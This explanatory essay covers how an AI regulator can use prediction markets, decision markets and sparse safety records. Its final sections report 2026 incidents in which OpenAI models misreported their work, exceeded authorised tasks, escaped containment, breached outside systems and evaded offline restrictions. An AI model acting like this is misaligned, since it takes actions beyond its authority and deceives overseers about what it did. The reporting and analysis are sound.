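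She also has to avoid counting evidence twice. If a developer publishes a worrying test result and the price jumps from 2 to 9 cents, traders have already made the adjustment, and multiplying the new odds by five again would raise her estimate to about 33%. She should update a market price only on evidence that traders lacked, such as confidential test results a developer has given her office.

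## Forecasts that change the decision they inform

Before adopting a rule, a regulator needs to compare the expected harm with and without it. Conditional markets seem to offer this comparison. A conditional market is a prediction market whose operator cancels every trade unless a stated condition is met. In one market, traders would bet on how much harm a model would cause if the regulator restricted it, and in another, on how much it would cause if she didn't.

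The two prices can mislead her even if traders are well informed and nobody manipulates the market. Regulators tend to restrict the models that worry them most, so the prices partly reflect why regulators adopt a rule rather than what the rule does. Traders also try to predict how she will react to the prices, which changes the prices she sees.

### Why a helpful rule can look harmful

Suppose a fifth of new models are highly dangerous, and regulators restrict 90% of these and 10% of the others. A restriction halves the chance of serious harm, from 10% to 5% for a highly dangerous model and from 1% to 0.5% for any other. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 models.

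| | Restricted | Not restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Highly dangerous models | 180, of which 9 cause harm | 20, of which 2 cause harm |
| Other models | 80, of which 0.4 cause harm | 720, of which 7.2 cause harm |
| All models | 260, of which 9.4 cause harm | 740, of which 9.2 cause harm |
| Share that cause harm | 3.6% | 1.2% |

Harm would occur in 1.4% of cases if regulators restricted all 1,000 models, and in 2.8% if they restricted none. But traders who can't tell which kind of model they are betting on will pay about 3.6 cents for a $1 contract on harm if regulators restrict the model, and about 1.2 cents for one on harm if they don't. A regulator who took these prices as the effect of the rule would wrongly conclude that restriction triples the risk.

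Statisticians call this confounding. People in hospital, for example, die more often than people at home, mostly because they were ill when they arrived. The prices are correct as forecasts of what will happen to restricted models, but the regulator wants to know what would happen to the same model under each option.

In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight gives an example from a play-money market. In 2022 its prices implied an 18% chance that somebody would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. Traders may have thought a no-fly zone would lead to clashes with Russian aircraft. But they may also have thought leaders willing to declare one would take other aggressive steps, in which case the zone itself might add little to the danger.

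Careful timing removes part of the problem. If a contract covers a decision next month and harm over the following two years, the harm can't have caused the decision, but a hidden danger can still cause both.

The regulator could also publish her assessment of each model before trading starts. In the example, traders would then price a highly dangerous model at 5 cents with a restriction and 10 cents without one, which is the comparison she wants. Running a separate market for each danger rating works similarly. Either method works only if the published rating covers everything that affects both her decision and the harm. Dynomight warns that choosing the right controls is usually hard and sometimes impossible.

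### Letting the market decide

The economist Robin Hanson proposed choosing policies with conditional markets, a system he calls futarchy. Voters or their representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy if traders expected welfare to be higher with it than without it. For AI, a legislature might define the harm it wants to avoid and adopt a testing rule if traders expected less harm under the rule.

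Letting market prices alone determine the decision partly answers the confounding objection. The prices in the example were misleading because regulators knew something that traders didn't. Under this rule, regulators' private knowledge can't influence the decision.

But traders also have different information. dynomight imagines a blogger who will reconsider a banned commenter only if traders put the chance of readmission above 25%. Suppose the price is 30% and a trader thinks it should be 20%. She will lose her bet if she is wrong, but if she is right, the price will probably drop below 25% and the operator will cancel the bet. Sceptics therefore have little reason to trade, and the price stays too high.

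The best reply is that the market can still rank the options correctly. Suppose traders can buy contracts on two safeguards, and a regulator will require the one whose contract has the higher price. That contract pays $1 if the safeguard stops the next attack, and buyers of the other contract get their money back. Everyone knows that safeguard A stops 70% of attacks. Safeguard B has a 60% chance of stopping every attack and a 40% chance of stopping none, and some traders will find out which before the market closes. An uninformed trader should be willing to pay more than 70 cents for B, because if B turns out to be useless, its price will collapse and she will get a refund.

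The early price of B is then a poor estimate of how well it works, but the regulator still chooses B if it works and A if it doesn't. If nobody investigates B, a trader has to be more careful about placing an order that would raise B's price above A's, because her purchase would cause the regulator to choose B and she would have paid over 70 cents for a contract worth 60.

This reply depends on someone having enough money to correct a mistaken belief. In the example of the 1,000 models, suppose that a market must choose one policy for all new models before anyone knows which are dangerous. Traders believe that the market would choose restriction only if there were evidence of high danger, so they price harm at 5 cents with restriction and 2.8 cents without it. The market therefore rejects a rule that would have halved the risk.

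A trader may realise that a contract on harm under restriction, priced at 5 cents, is worth only 1.4. She can sell it, but the operator will cancel her trades unless the price falls below 2.8 cents, so she profits only if she can push it that far, alone or with others. Somebody probably would in a busy market, but the wrong price could last in one with few traders.

Hanson's proposal is therefore easiest to defend when the market is busy and makes the decision alone. A regulator who must give reasons for her decisions could hardly let a market make them. She also needs more than a ranking, because whether a rule is worth its cost depends on how much harm it prevents.

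### How a trader can profit from a worse decision

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm found another weakness in markets that choose between options. According to the summary in *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026), a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can gain in some of these markets by causing a worse option to be chosen.

For example, suppose the regulator pays forecasters for improving the estimate of how well each safeguard works, and the current estimates are 80% for A and 30% for B. The last forecaster knows that the estimate for A is right but that B is 70% effective. If she corrects B to 70%, the regulator still chooses A, so nobody learns how well B works and she earns nothing for her correction. She earns nothing on A either, because its estimate was already right.

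If the forecaster also lowers the forecast for A to 69%, the regulator chooses B. Under a common scoring rule based on squared errors, with $1,000 at stake, she expects to earn $160 for raising the forecast for B from 30% to 70%. Her false forecast for A costs her nothing because nobody uses A. The public gets a safeguard that stops 70% of attacks instead of 80%.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) explains that no scoring rule reliably solves this problem if the regulator always picks the option with the best forecast. Yiling Chen and colleagues developed the known remedy, which is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide the payments for each option by that chance.

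Suppose the regulator chooses the safeguard with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. When the regulator chooses the less favoured safeguard, the forecaster's score is multiplied by 20. An honest forecaster who corrects B then expects 0.05 × 20 × $160, which is again $160. She can't increase this by making B the favourite, because the multiplier shrinks as the chance of B being chosen grows. Understating A now costs her about $12 on average, so she earns the most by being honest. Forecasters don't need to know the chances, as long as they trust that neither is zero.

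The 2021 paper shows how to run such a market with ordinary contracts. A contract on B might pay $20 if the regulator chooses B and it works. If the regulator has a 5% chance of choosing B, and B has a 70% chance of working, a fair price for the contract is 70 cents. Buyers pay in advance, so they can't default, whereas under direct scoring a forecaster who made the estimate worse could owe 20 times the usual penalty.

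### Random decisions and their price

Random choice also removes confounding, because a coin flip doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On any roll from 1 to 19, the operator returns everyone's money and the decision maker decides however she likes, including by following the prices. On a 20, a coin flip decides and the bets stand, so traders make money only by predicting what happens after a random choice.

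Cancelling the other bets is essential. If regulators in the 1,000-model example flipped a coin for some models but let every bet stand, they would have to flip it for about 58% of models just to make the two prices equal, at 2 cents each. If only the bets on the coin-flip models stand, the prices are immediately correct, at 1.4 and 2.8 cents.

But when the operator cancels 19 bets in 20, traders have only a twentieth of the usual incentive to do research. Manipulation also becomes cheaper, so a developer that expected to lose $500,000 by pushing down a price would expect to lose only $25,000. The operator can offset both effects by making the stakes 20 times larger. It can also run many markets at once. In one of dynomight's proposals, a funder would open markets on 100 possible experiments, carry out a random 5% of them, and use the forecasts to help choose among the rest.

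A regulator can reasonably choose at random when the options are easy to reverse. For example, she could decide at random which of several ordinary models get an extra month of testing. Random choice is much riskier when one option is irreversible.

In the earlier two-period example, releasing a model brought a benefit of 2 but risked an irreversible loss of 20. If the chance of the loss is 30%, release is worth −4 on average and waiting is worth 0.7. A 5% chance of releasing the model anyway lowers the expected value of waiting by 0.05 × 4.7, or about 0.24. If the loss is 1,000, the same 5% chance lowers it by about 15, more than seven times the benefit of a safe release.

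She could reduce the chance of release to 0.1%, which would cut this cost to about 0.3. But she would have to multiply payments for forecasts about release by 1,000. Wang and Pfeiffer note that small probabilities make rewards highly variable and expose whoever runs the market to very large losses. Few forecasters would do careful work for a reward they will almost certainly never receive. And if the random release did happen and caused a disaster, having honest forecasts would not help the victims.

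A regulator might randomise only in the safe direction, by sometimes restricting models she considers harmless. This would give her honest forecasts about those models, but not about what would happen if she released models she considers dangerous.

Hanson has suggested using chance events instead. A market on how an election result affects the risk of war could let bets stand only if the vote is almost tied, when the winner is close to random. A regulator with a capability threshold could do something similar, without anyone having to decide at random whether to release a dangerous model. Suppose models that score above 45% on a hacking test need extra safeguards. A contract could cover only models that score 44% or 46%, which should be about equally dangerous. The regulator would learn little from this about a model that scores 80%, and developers may try to score just below the threshold.

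### Forecasting a test result instead

The regulator could also pay forecasters according to something she will observe whatever she decides. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose using a proxy such as her own private evidence about one of the options. She asks forecasters to predict that evidence, pays them for accuracy, and then picks the option that looks best, without randomizing her choice.

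Suppose the regulator has commissioned a test that flags two thirds of dangerous models and one third of safe ones, and keeps the result secret from the forecaster. A forecaster who is 90% sure that a model is dangerous should give the test a 63% chance of flagging it (0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3), and the regulator can work backwards from that 63% to the forecaster's 90%. If the test flagged the model, the odds that it is dangerous double from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1, or about 95%. If it didn't, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. She can refuse release in either case and still pay the forecaster, because the payment depends only on the forecast and the test result.

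A regulator who lacks evidence of her own can use one of two variants of the method. In the first, she offers a single adviser a share of whatever she gains from the decision, which gives him a reason to report his evidence truthfully, and the other forecasters predict his report. In the second, two people report separately and she rewards them for agreeing, with a correction based on earlier tasks so that they can't profit by always giving the same answer. The second variant suits harms that take years to appear, because she can pay everyone before the harms appear. Both variants fail if the people who supply the evidence collude with the forecasters.

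Proxy forecasting therefore avoids the need to try a dangerous option, but only if the regulator can verify the proxy and it is correlated with how well each option would turn out. If a developer has trained its model to behave well in tests, forecasters will correctly predict a good result and the regulator will learn nothing about the danger. The calculation also assumes that forecasters' evidence is independent of the test once the truth is known. If they have all seen an earlier version of the same test, she will count the same evidence twice.

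She would also need to know how often the test flags dangerous models and how often it flags safe ones. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, software agents learned to use the forecasts over repeated rounds and did about as well as a statistical model with access to all their information, but a regulator deciding about irreversible releases doesn't get repeated rounds.

None of these payment schemes deals fully with forecasters who care about the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that earlier work on decision markets assumed forecasters had no such interest. An employee with shares in an AI company could lose far more from a restriction than any forecasting prize would pay her.

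### A price that defeats itself

A price can also fail as a forecast because the regulator promises to act on it. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of causing serious harm, and a restriction would cut that chance to 2%. Suppose also that the law automatically imposes the restriction if the price of a contract on harm reaches 10 cents.

If the price is 10 cents or more, the restriction applies and the contract is worth only 2 cents, so traders sell. If the price is below 10 cents, the restriction doesn't apply and the contract is worth 15 cents, so traders buy. No price matches what the contract would be worth at that price, even if every trader knows both probabilities exactly.

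Siemroth (2018), in *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets*, calls this a self-defeating prophecy and gives the example of a bank in trouble. If traders who know about the trouble sell the bank's bonds cheaply, the regulator notices and guarantees the bank, and the sellers lose money because the bonds rise above the price they sold at. If they trade at high prices instead, the regulator sees no need to help, and the buyers lose money.

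A regulator who uses judgement instead of an automatic rule faces a related problem. Suppose traders expect her to find and restrict the model with the 15% risk. The contract on it then trades at 2 cents, the same as a contract on a model whose risk was 2% to begin with. She can't tell from the price which model needs a restriction.

### What bank regulators can learn from prices

*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses this problem for bank supervisors, company boards and others who watch a market price before deciding whether to intervene. In the model, traders know the true condition of a firm. The regulator sees the price and has imprecise information of her own. She wants to intervene only if the firm's condition is bad enough, and intervention makes the firm more valuable.

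In a simplified version, a bank's shares would be worth $40 without help, and help adds $20. The regulator wants to help any bank whose shares would otherwise be worth less than $50. If traders expect the rescue, they price the shares at $60. A healthier bank that needs no help may also trade at $60, so the regulator can't tell the two apart by price. The same problem affects every price between $50 and $70, even though traders know exactly which banks are in trouble.

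Her own information can resolve the ambiguity. The price narrows the bank's value to two possibilities, $40 or $60, and she can tell which is right if a bank examination is accurate to within $10 on its own. If the examination is much less precise, she can't follow her preferred policy, and there may be no consistent set of prices. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers stop quoting prices because they would lose money. Even if the examination is just precise enough, she may misread the market and intervene too often if she watches share prices, or too rarely if she watches debt prices.

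The confusion doesn't arise when intervention lowers the price. If the regulator closes weak banks and their shareholders lose money, bad news and the expected closure both push the share price down, so a lower price always means a weaker bank. This suggests that a regulator who expects a restriction to hurt an AI developer might learn more from the company's share price than from a contract on harm. But share prices also fall for many reasons unrelated to danger.

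Some evidence from real banks fits the model. Bond and colleagues cite a study in which the price of weaker banks' debt rose after unexpectedly poor examination ratings, presumably because investors expected supervisors to step in. Other studies found only a weak relationship between a bank's risk and the price of its debt when government support was likely.

Bond and colleagues consider several ways to recover the lost information:

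- **Watching two kinds of security.** Prices of both shares and debt rule out the cases in which a regulator with fairly good information intervenes too much or too little. They don't help a regulator whose information is poor.
- **Publishing her own information.** This has the same benefit and the same limit. A bank may also give examiners less access if it knows they will publish what they find.
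- **Opening a market on the intervention itself.** A contract that pays $1 if she intervenes would trade near $1 for the $40 bank and near zero for the $60 bank. In the model, this lets her follow her preferred policy however poor her own information is, but outsiders must be able to verify whether she intervened.

She could also commit in advance to a rule based only on the price, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a workable rule must give every bank a different price. In the simplified example, she would have to depart from her preferred policy for a range of bank values at least $20 wide. A suitable rule at least keeps the market working when her information is poor.

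### Relying less on prices to learn more from them

This model assumes that the market already combines everything traders know. But traders may put less effort and money into acting on their information if they expect the government to use the price. Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, conclude that a government should sometimes commit to relying less on market prices, and sometimes limit transparency, to avoid damaging the information in those prices.

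*Government intervention and information aggregation by prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2011), an earlier version with a somewhat different model, describes one way this can happen. Traders dislike risk, and a government that uses its own information to help weak firms makes their shares less risky to hold. Traders then bet more heavily on what they know, and prices become more informative. If the government relies more on the price and less on its own information, it loses this benefit.

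Once trading is over, the government will always be tempted to use the price fully, so it has to commit beforehand to limiting the weight it gives the price. The 2011 paper suggests appointing an official who is overconfident about her own information. Publishing a limit on that weight seems more practical.

The 2011 version reaches the opposite conclusion for policies that make bad firms worse off, such as closing weak banks. Under these policies, the government's own information adds to traders' risk, and its greater reliance on prices encourages them to trade. A regulator therefore has to know whether her action would offset the bad news or add to it.

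The advice on disclosure also differs between models. In Bond and colleagues' bank model, it is better for the regulator to publish what she knows. In the 2011 model, traders have less reason to use their own information if she publishes what she knows about a firm she might help, but more reason if she publishes her policy goals. Siemroth finds that disclosure is most useful when her decisions strongly affect the asset's value, because traders then worry most about what she will do. It therefore looks safer for her to explain in advance how she will decide than to publish everything she knows about a particular AI model.

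### Laboratory tests

Economists have tested some of these ideas with contingent capital bonds, bank debt that converts into shares when the bank gets into trouble. If conversion depends on a market price, traders have to predict the conversion and the price at the same time.

Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2014), in *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market‐Price Triggers*, ran laboratory markets with contingent capital bonds. In some markets, the bonds converted automatically once the price crossed a fixed trigger, while in others a participant acting as regulator looked at prices and decided whether to convert them. Both arrangements led to inefficient outcomes and conversion errors, as the theory predicts.

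A later experiment by Davis and Prescott (2017) compared the two arrangements more closely. When conversion reduced the value of existing shares, leaving the decision to regulators generally led to fewer errors than a fixed trigger, particularly if the regulators had information of their own. The fixed trigger led to fewer errors in several settings where conversion increased the value of those shares, including one that let regulators delay. The Cleveland Fed's summary of this research, *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018), notes that price triggers are forward-looking but that prices may become less informative just when a bank is in distress.

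A restriction that makes a dangerous model safer resembles the second case, in which the intervention offsets the bad news. The experiments are therefore some evidence that an official's judgement will not always improve on a fixed rule. But laboratory markets have known payoffs and settle quickly, advantages that AI regulators lack.

### What a regulator could do

The banking research supports using market prices alongside a regulator's own tests, but not in place of them. Her tests are useful in themselves and also help her tell whether a low price means a model is safe or that traders expect her to restrict it.

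She could also attach only mild duties to a price. Suppose a price of 10 cents triggers an outside review instead of the restriction, and the review reduces the risk from 15% to 12%. Traders can then settle on 12 cents, which is above the trigger and matches the risk after the review. Siemroth similarly finds that policy based on market prices works better when it has a smaller effect on the asset. But if traders expect the review to lead to the full restriction more than a fifth of the time, the expected risk drops below 10% and the contradiction returns.

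The regulator could ask traders how dangerous a model would be if she didn't restrict it. The market operator would cancel a contract on harm from the model if she restricted it, so an expected restriction would no longer lower the price. But if she restricts every model whose contract trades above 10 cents, the operator cancels all of those contracts, and traders earn nothing for correctly pricing one at 15 cents. A rival company could push the price for a safe model from 5 cents to 11 and get its money back when the restriction cancelled the contract. The remaining contracts would cover only models she had judged safe, which brings back confounding.

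She could try to calculate the risk without intervention from two ordinary contracts. Suppose a contract on harm costs 4.6 cents, a contract on her restricting the model costs 80 cents, and the risk after a restriction would be 2%. If r is the risk without one,

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × r = 4.6%, so r = 15%.

A 1-cent error in the harm contract's price would change the answer to 10% or 20%. If the restriction contract cost 95 cents, the same error would change the answer by 20 percentage points, so the method is least accurate when traders are nearly sure that she will act. It also assumes that she is no more likely to restrict the model if it is dangerous. If traders are unsure about the danger but expect her to find out, the calculation will understate r.

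A better contract would settle regardless of what the regulator decides. It could, for example, cover only the period before a restriction takes effect. If the law gives developers 90 days to comply, traders could bet on incidents during those 90 days. Such a contract would settle quickly but provide little information about slower harms, and the regulator could hardly give developers 90 days if the harm were irreversible.

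Alternatively, a panel of experts could judge afterwards what would have happened without the restriction. Traders would then be predicting the panel's opinion, and the panel might be no better informed than they are.

For the gravest harms, the most practical thing to forecast is probably the result of a test that an independent laboratory will run whatever the regulator decides. Traders could bet, for instance, on how many novices will complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks with a model's help. The laboratory could run the trial under controlled access even if the regulator blocked the model's release, so no bets would be cancelled. The regulator would still need a separate estimate of how much a given result raises the chance of an epidemic.

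## What a few decisions can show about calibration

A regulator can't tell from one outcome whether her probabilities are well calibrated; she has to compare many forecasts with what happened. If she gives a release a 5% chance of disaster and nothing happens, the true chance could have been 0.1%, 5% or 30%. If a disaster does follow, 5% may still have been right, because events with a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty.

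The number of forecasts needed to check a forecaster's calibration depends on how rare the events are. If she gives 200 independent events a 10% chance each and is well calibrated, usually between 12 and 28 of them will happen. If the true chance is 20%, about 40 will happen, and the mistake will be obvious. But if she gives 100 independent events a 1% chance each and is right, there is a 37% chance that none of them will happen. If the true chance is only 0.1%, that rises to 90%. A record with no events is therefore weak evidence about which figure is right.

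### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose the regulator approves ten models and no disaster follows. If every approval carries the same risk p and the outcomes are independent, the chance of this clean record is

(1 − p)^10.

At p = 26%, the chance of a clean record is 5%. Any higher risk would make a clean record even less likely, so 26% is the 95% upper bound on the risk per approval.

| Approvals, all without disaster | 95% upper bound on the risk per approval |
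|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After about 30 approvals, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of approvals. A regulator who approves ten models a year needs about 30 years to bring the bound down to 1%. A single disaster in that time would raise the number of approvals she needs from about 300 to 473. The true risk may be far below the bound, but she can't establish that from a short record.

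She may only want to know which of two advisers to trust. Suppose one puts the risk at 1% per approval and the other at 5%, and she starts out thinking that each is equally likely to be right. An approval without disaster has a 99% chance on the first view and a 95% chance on the second, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the first adviser by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. To reach odds of 20 to 1, she needs

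1.042^n = 20, so n ≈ 73.

Even if the first adviser is right, there is a 52% chance of at least one disaster in 73 approvals. Each approval is five times as likely to end in disaster if the second adviser is right, so it would take about 39 more approvals without a disaster to offset the evidence from a single one.

The biorisk survey's estimates of the annual chance of an epidemic, 0.3% and 1.5%, are even harder to tell apart. Each year without an epidemic multiplies the odds in favour of the lower estimate by 0.997/0.985, so it would take about 248 such years to reach odds of 20 to 1.

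### Why changing models make the record weaker

These calculations assume that every approval carries the same risk, but new AI models are usually more capable than earlier ones. In a deliberately extreme example, the first model has a 0.05% risk of disaster and the risk doubles with each release. There is a 57% chance that the first ten releases all pass without disaster. The eleventh would have a 51% risk, about twice the upper bound that the regulator calculated from her clean record.

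The calculations also assume that outcomes are independent, but they aren't when models share a weakness. If ten models rely on the same safeguard, and it either withstands a certain attack or doesn't, she learns little more about that attack from ten approvals than from one. For a single approval, the upper bound is 95%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study this problem for safety-critical software. Failures often come in clusters, as when a self-driving car makes several mistakes in a row after driving conditions change. Salako and Zhao find that assuming that test results are independent is sometimes harmless, but that in other cases an assessor should have less confidence after a perfect run than after a run with some failures. This is presumably because a few isolated failures are evidence against clustering, while a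 perfect run doesn't show whether failures cluster.

### What failure-free software proves

Aviation engineers faced the same shortage of evidence when aircraft began to depend on software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. If engineers ran ten copies continuously, they would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait about 114 years.

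Engineers could instead fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a system has run for some time without failing, an observer with no other relevant knowledge should give even odds that it will run as long again without failing. By this rule, ten years without an AI catastrophe would justify only even odds of another ten.

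They apply a similar rule to repeated successes. After n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After ten clean approvals, the chance that the next one is also clean is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance of disaster. The 8% is lower than the 26% in the table because it averages over all possible levels of risk, while the table gives an upper limit.

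Most regulators know more than this imaginary observer. But Littlewood and Strigini show that when the required reliability is very high, most of the confidence has to come from prior knowledge. Someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours, and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, must roughly believe that before the test begins.

They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse than the original it could be. So a developer who retrains a model after an incident can't simply add the new model's clean record to the old one's.

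In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible, but an assessor then has to trust the simulation and the program that judges its results. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what can be proved, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. When the evidence falls short of a requirement, they would accept a looser requirement at first, openly, as a political choice about risk, rather than overstate the evidence. This is also good advice for an AI regulator, who should say so if she approves a model without being able to show that its risk is below 1%.

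### Using partial prior knowledge

A regulator may be able to defend one or two beliefs about the risk, but not a probability for every possible level of it. Conservative Bayesian inference suits this situation. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) laid the basis for the method. As Salako and Zhao explain it, an assessor states only the beliefs she can justify, considers every prior that fits them, and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

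Suppose the regulator is 80% confident that the risk per approval is at most 0.1%, and she wants to be confident that it is at most 1%. The most pessimistic prior puts 80% of the probability at exactly 0.1% and the other 20% just above 1%. After n clean approvals, her confidence is

0.8 × 0.999^n / (0.8 × 0.999^n + 0.2 × 0.99^n).

After ten approvals, this is 81%, barely above the 80% she started with. It reaches 91% after 100 approvals and 95% after 173. Without her prior knowledge, she would need 300 approvals to reach 95%. However, she has to justify the initial 80% with other evidence, such as tests or an analysis of the safeguards.

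The method can also give partial credit for experience gained under different conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The car itself stays the same, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. A new AI model changes the system itself, and if it is much more capable than the last one, a regulator could hardly be 90% sure that it is no more dangerous.

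A regulator could limit early exposure while the evidence builds up. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a proposal to deploy self-driving vehicles in stages, using conservative estimates of how long they will run without failure. A regulator could similarly let a developer offer a model to 1,000 users before 100,000. But if only one user in ten million is a capable terrorist, a trial that small would probably miss the danger.

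### Nobody sees what a blocked model would have done

Suppose two regulators each review 100 models, approve 80 and block 20, and no disaster follows any of the approvals. Their records are identical even if one regulator blocked 20 models that would have caused disasters and the other blocked 20 harmless ones.

Statisticians know this as the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases him. Judges don't release defendants at random, so it is hard to tell from the behaviour of those released whether an algorithm would make better decisions.

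D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem at a company that made small loans. When an algorithm refused a loan that the staff had approved, he could easily check its decision because the company had a record of whether the borrower repaid. He could not check the algorithm's decision to approve someone the staff had refused, because no loan had been made.

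A regulator can therefore test a stricter threshold against her record much more easily than a looser one. If she considers lowering the trigger level to catch 15 of the 80 approved models, she can look up how many of those 15 caused harm. But if she considers raising it to release 15 of the 20 blocked models, the number that would cause disasters could be anything from 0 to 15. Over time she will learn about some of her misses but almost nothing about her false alarms.

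One remedy uses cases where decision makers disagree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a paper on correcting for these missing outcomes, notes that Kleinberg and co-authors and Lakkaraju and co-authors both focus on cases of disagreement. If a lenient judge releases people whom a strict judge would have detained, those people's later behaviour is evidence about the strict judge's decisions. But this method requires many similar cases. A country that blocks an AI model could learn something if another country approves it, but there would be few such models, and a disaster abroad might also harm the country that blocked the model.

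D'Amour also discusses a method by Ben-Michael and co-authors that randomises who receives an algorithm's advice and leaves the final decisions to people. If chance decides which loan officers get the advice, officers with and without it should see about the same share of applicants who would default. The group with fewer defaults among its approved loans must then have refused more of these applicants, even though nobody can tell which of the refused applicants would have defaulted. A regulator could compare two review procedures this way without randomising which models are released, but would need enough bad outcomes to make the comparison.

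### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

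The decision seems reasonable given what OpenAI knew, because its tests directly measured behaviour it wanted to prevent. But nobody will find out what would have happened if OpenAI had released the model as planned. If one forecaster had given the release a 0.1% chance of causing a serious accident and another had given it 10%, neither would ever be proved right or wrong. Shelving the model may have prevented an accident, or kept a useful product from people it would not have harmed. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved in some areas. If OpenAI corrects the faults and releases a later version without incident, that will be evidence about the later version rather than the one it shelved.

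### Disasters that end the record

Some disasters would leave nobody to record them. If 1,000 civilisations each faced a 1% risk of extinction every year, and another 1,000 each faced a 0.1% risk, about 605 of the first group and 951 of the second would survive 50 years. Every survivor in both groups would have a history without extinction.

People disagree about whether survivors can treat their own survival as evidence of a low risk. Some argue that they can, because survival is more likely in the safer group, while others argue that they can't, because no one could observe anything else. The regulator doesn't need to settle this, because even on the first view, 50 years of survival multiply the odds in favour of the lower risk by only about 1.6 (951/605).

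A milder form of the problem, survivorship bias, affects ordinary records. If the companies with the worst accidents go bankrupt and stop reporting, a survey of the remaining companies will make the industry look safer than it was. A regulator can largely prevent this by collecting reports when accidents happen and keeping them after a company closes.

### Near misses in 2026

Near misses are more common than disasters, so a regulator can collect evidence from them sooner. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the safety of machine-learning components, mentions near misses, tests and field data as evidence for safety claims. It also notes that self-driving cars would have to drive an impractical number of miles to show that catastrophic failures are rare.

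OpenAI's models were involved in several such incidents in 2026. Free Press Journal reports that, from July, two of them escaped containment, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Another accessed an Australian health system database. According to Mint, on 20 September an agent in training got round the restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The breaches of Hugging Face and the health database were security failures, and they count as near misses only because they did not become catastrophes.

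These incidents are strong evidence about one step in a risk model. A regulator who had assumed that containment almost never fails should now give failure a much higher probability. She can also take a detection time and a response time from the September incident, which she would otherwise have had to guess.

But the incidents are very weak evidence about the chance that a breach leads to a catastrophe. Three breaches without a catastrophe give a 95% upper bound of 63% on that chance, by the same arithmetic as three clean approvals. They are almost equally compatible with a 1% chance and a one-in-a-million chance. At three breaches a year, the first would mean a catastrophe about once every 33 years, and the second about once every 333,000 years.

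The regulator can't calculate a failure rate from three incidents without knowing how many training runs and tests passed without a breach. The number of reported incidents also depends partly on how carefully a company looks. Rai reports that OpenAI was still reviewing its models' actions and said it could uncover more incidents. A developer with good monitoring may report more near misses than a careless one, so penalising companies for each report could discourage them from looking.

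Simulations avoid the problem of the missing total because testers know how many attempts they ran. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on. Such tests can show that a tendency is growing, but not how often a real attack would succeed.

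The response to a near miss can also change the risk that the near miss revealed. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. The earlier rate of breaches will overstate the future risk if the precautions work, and understate it if later models become better at evading controls.

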